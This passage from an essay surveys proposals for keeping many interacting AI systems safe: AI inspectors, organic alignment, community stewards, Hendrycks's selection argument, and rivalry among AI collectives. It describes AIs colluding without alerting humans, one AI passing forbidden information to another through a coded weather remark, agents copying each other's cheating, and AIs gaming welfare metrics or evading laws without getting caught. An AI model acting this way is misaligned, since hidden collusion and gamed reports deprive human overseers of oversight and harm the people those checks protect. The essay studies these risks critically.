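The reader also objected that, even if the rules lasted, a superintelligent AI could exploit people's predictable mistakes by offering deals that they would accept and regret. It might buy a town's power station for a price that looked generous, after predicting that electricity would soon be worth far more. To prevent this, someone would have to determine which deals are good for people, including when people misjudge their own interests. That is a large part of the problem of giving AIs the right values.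 Human advisers would be little help against a much smarter negotiator, so people would need AIs that actually served their interests.

### Checks and balances

Evans and colleagues also want power to check power, but they put more weight on government. Companies now train AIs largely by having people rate their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents, so they propose "institutional alignment", which relies on mutual checks and defined roles, some of them filled by humans. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by another branch of government. Each public AI would have its own assigned values, such as transparency or due process.

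The best argument for AI inspectors is that people cannot do this work alone. A financial regulator with spreadsheets is unlikely to detect collusion between AI trading systems. But an AI inspector helps only if it reports what it finds. If the inspector and the company's AI are copies of the same model, or have merged their goals, their separation is only formal. In the July 2026 incident, investigators found no agent that had alerted a human.

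Even honest inspectors may miss hidden messages. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft. They forbade it to reveal the information but allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice. An inspector would therefore need to be about as good at reading such messages as the AIs it was watching.

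Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues (2024) expect AIs to form networks in which they keep learning and share what they learn. If one unit detected a cyberattack, for instance, the others could respond at once, much as an immune system does. Loughborough University reports that the researchers see a risk that unethical or illicit knowledge would spread just as quickly. They think the network would be safer because each unit would keep its own objectives, and Soltoggio expects this to produce a "democracy of AI agents" instead of domination by a few large systems.

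Separate objectives would make it harder for one unit to turn the whole network against humans, but they would not stop harmful habits from spreading. Vaid's agents copied each other's cheating without any shared plan. A democracy of AIs could also vote against humans. If humans had few votes, they would be safe only as long as most of the AIs had some reason to protect them.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that AIs with different goals could form an alliance, called an AI Leviathan, to stop any member that tried to seize power. The comparison is with early human hunters. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the others, but hunters had weapons that made even the strongest man vulnerable, so weaker people could band together against a bully. Hendrycks thinks an AI Leviathan may be the best defence against a selfish AI, but says it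 could fail if one AI became stronger than all the others together or if the allies turned on humans.

To prevent the second failure, Hendrycks suggests making the AIs depend on humans, perhaps by designing them to work properly only if people are doing well. Corals and the algae inside them depend on each other in this way. However, the dependence between AIs and humans would be artificial. An AI that escaped it could work more efficiently, so competition would favour AIs that did.

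### Alignment modelled on living bodies

Softmax, a company led by Emmett Shear, hopes AIs could come to care about a whole that includes humans. Its *Align to flourish* contrasts two ways to make AIs behave well. In hierarchical alignment, an AI follows a person's orders or a list of rules, which works until the person or the rules are wrong. In organic alignment, members of a group depend on each other and adopt the group's healthy development as a shared goal. Liver and muscle cells, for example, do different work but both serve the body. Softmax plans to have AIs learn this in small groups in simple simulated worlds, then treat each successful group as a member of a larger one, and eventually include humans.

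Shear has said that hierarchical alignment fails like a coup, while organic alignment fails like cancer, when a member starts growing at the expense of the rest. Because every member has to keep adjusting to the whole, and any adjustment can go wrong, the group also needs the equivalent of an immune system to stop members that no longer serve it. In Shear's view, an AI that tries to become a singleton is already cancerous.

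A critic asked Shear whether this would survive if attacking were much easier than defending. Shear answered that cells have to be good at staying aligned and that the immune system has to respond when they fail. His answer doesn't settle the question, because an immune system works only if the body can survive the damage done before it responds.

Suppose a society has a million agents, ten of which turn against it each year, and its defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is almost 10 per cent a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 per cent over ten years. That agent might damage only a single data centre before others contain it if defence is easy, but it might release an engineered disease or disable every power station if attack is easy. Organic alignment would then have to make such agents extremely rare, and the immune system would add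 little safety.

The critic also doubted the appeal to nature. Evolution cannot plan a body from the top down, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that planning works badly. It is also unclear whether AIs trained in this way would care about the group or would cooperate only while it benefited them. Bodies also constantly sacrifice their cells, and a person who became a small part of a larger organism might have as little control over their own survival as a skin cell does. An immune system that attacks whatever stops contributing might eventually attack humans.

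### Whether AIs that care for one community can last

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed a more local version of these ideas with plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade. Tang expects people to do better with many limited AIs than with one general protector. Each AI would be the steward of one community, helping its members work together and having no goals beyond it. Tang calls these stewards Kami, after the spirits of Japanese tradition. People would first learn to control current systems, such as video recommenders, then use them to improve human cooperation before building anything stronger.

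Tang and plex disagreed about whether such stewards could last. Tang hoped that a larger agent might absorb smaller ones and still represent them, as cells did with mitochondria. But plex expected competition to make the human part irrelevant, because agents that consulted humans less would decide faster, win more often, and eventually drop the humans.

plex illustrated the danger with the Culture, the fictional civilisation of Iain M. Banks's novels, in which superintelligent Minds run huge ships for the benefit of the people aboard. This works in the novels, plex argued, because the Minds share a commitment to sentient life and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If they competed for power instead, those that spent least on their passengers would gradually win. A rule that each ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would produce the cheapest treatment that met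 the rule. Tang compared this to a person who has to keep a garden and fills it with plastic plants. plex added that the other Minds might well notice the plastic, but without a shared system for punishing it they would have no way to stop it.

This might happen slowly. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One looks after humans and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on them and grows by 10 per cent. The group that looks after humans has about 29 per cent of the combined resources after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 500.

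But the caring group would be more than 5,000 times richer after the first century than at the start. Its humans could live very well as long as the other group respected its property. Falling behind faster competitors is therefore dangerous mainly if they can take what the slower ones have or outbid them for something essential. Tang and plex both saw this danger and agreed that someone must be able to stop a powerful AI from breaking the rules.

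Tang and plex differed on how hard that would be. Tang thought the major participants could make unlimited AIs unacceptable, as governments did with Freon, a gas that damaged the ozone layer. When governments committed to phasing out such gases under the Montreal Protocol, substitutes were not yet ready for large-scale use, and the deadline made companies develop them. plex replied that the substitutes were reasonably good and cheap, and that nobody had held back a technology as valuable as AI. It would also be easier for an AI's makers to conceal how far they had loosened its limits than for others to find out.

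Tang suggested that communities could publish continuous measurements of what people want and how they are doing, so that any drift from human preferences would be obvious. plex thought this would help for a while, but that a sufficiently capable AI could eventually make every measurement look good while people's lives got worse in ways nobody had thought to measure.

By the end they agreed on more than their starting points suggested. Both wanted a stable system that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves communities free to live as they like. Both would also count it a success if humanity became coordinated enough to notice that the next step in AI was unsafe and not take it. plex still expected that powerful AIs would need shared, reliable values to keep such a system stable. On that view, the local stewards would be a temporary measure that gives people time to try to work out those values.

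### Natural selection among AIs

plex's argument is a case of a more general one that Hendrycks makes. Evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

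Hendrycks gives the example of two companies, one that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Being useful to customers, or merely appearing useful, also helps an AI spread.

According to Hendrycks, the usual causes of cooperation would unite AIs with each other and leave humans out, producing a peaceful machine society without humans. Reciprocity would lead AIs to help only those who could help them in return. Hamilton's rule, which explains why organisms help their relatives, would give AIs no reason to help humans, who are not related to them. Competition between groups favours members that help their group, but a group made only of AIs would do better than one that also had to support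 people.

This argument depends on how strongly selection acts on AIs. Customers, courts and regulators also decide which AIs spread, and they can make law-breaking unprofitable. Companies may train a new model to reverse a trait that selection favoured in the old one. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is uncertain, but expects it to be high if AIs adapt quickly and competition is intense. He argues that selection would hurt AIs too, since it could lock them into arms races that waste resources and leave none of them better off.

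The AIs would therefore have their own reason to stop the competition that Hendrycks fears. A treaty that limited copying, or a singleton that decided which AIs to build, could end it. Humans would benefit if this happened while most of the powerful AIs still cared about them. If it happened later, the treaty or singleton could preserve whatever values were dominant by then.

Hendrycks recommends that people keep control over selection for as long as possible, so he advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades. This conflicts with Assadi's plan. Assadi argues that AIs without rights have nothing to lose by rebelling, and that slavery would create the kind of division between humans and AIs that makes a rebellion likely. He also thinks wages would improve selection, because companies could recover their costs only by training AIs that wanted to pay them back. The dispute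 depends partly on timing, because rights can give an AI a reason to keep the peace only once it is strong enough to break it. Before then, they mainly reduce people's ability to correct mistakes.

### Whether humans would gain from rivalry

If peace among machines could exclude humans, people might be safer when the machines are divided, as long as the rival collectives need human allies. Suppose collective A has 48 per cent of all power, B has 47 per cent and humans have 5 per cent, and any alliance with more than half can get its way. Neither collective can win alone, so each has a reason to offer humans good terms. If A and B merge, they have 95 per cent and no longer need humans. Humans could also lose their bargaining power if A grew to 60 per cent, because A would no longer need their support and B would gain little from it.

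If human support could decide the outcome and B expected humans to join A, B could restore its chances by destroying human power before the alliance formed. Humans would be safest if both sides expected them to stay neutral until one side attacked, and then to oppose the attacker. That would require humans to act together, which they find difficult, and each collective could try to win over a different group of them.

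Rivalry could also lead humans to give up power voluntarily. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they let AI weapons act on their own, and a certainty of losing the war if they do not. They might accept the risk. Their opponents would face the same choice, and in a long arms race both sides would face it many times. If each new weapon carried a separate 10 per cent risk, a loss of control would be more likely than not after seven weapons.

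Rivals also have less to spare for humans. A collective at peace could support all of humanity with a very small share of its resources, if it had even a slight wish to do so. A collective fighting for its survival might need the same electricity for defence, and its rival would gain an advantage by giving people none. Two collectives that both cared about humans could therefore neglect them, unless they agreed to give humans equal resources and each could check that the other did so.

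Humans in such a world might still have some power to deter AIs from attacking them. On AXRP, Assadi pointed out that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on armies they cannot defeat, and Filan added that AIs with very valuable equipment would have more to lose from sabotage. If humans owned 10 units of electricity and could destroy 12 units' worth of equipment while losing a war, the AIs would lose more than they gained by robbing them. This threat would weaken as the AIs improved their security.

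A division among machines would be least dangerous to humans if each side included both humans and machines. Assadi asks why future alliances should pit AIs against people when they could contain both, as rival companies and countries do now. Each side would then have human members to protect, and the machines could not agree to abandon humans without betraying their own allies. A war between mixed alliances could still kill a great many people. The alliances would also stay mixed only while the humans had something to offer, such as property, legal authority or votes, or while the AIs valued humans for their own sake.
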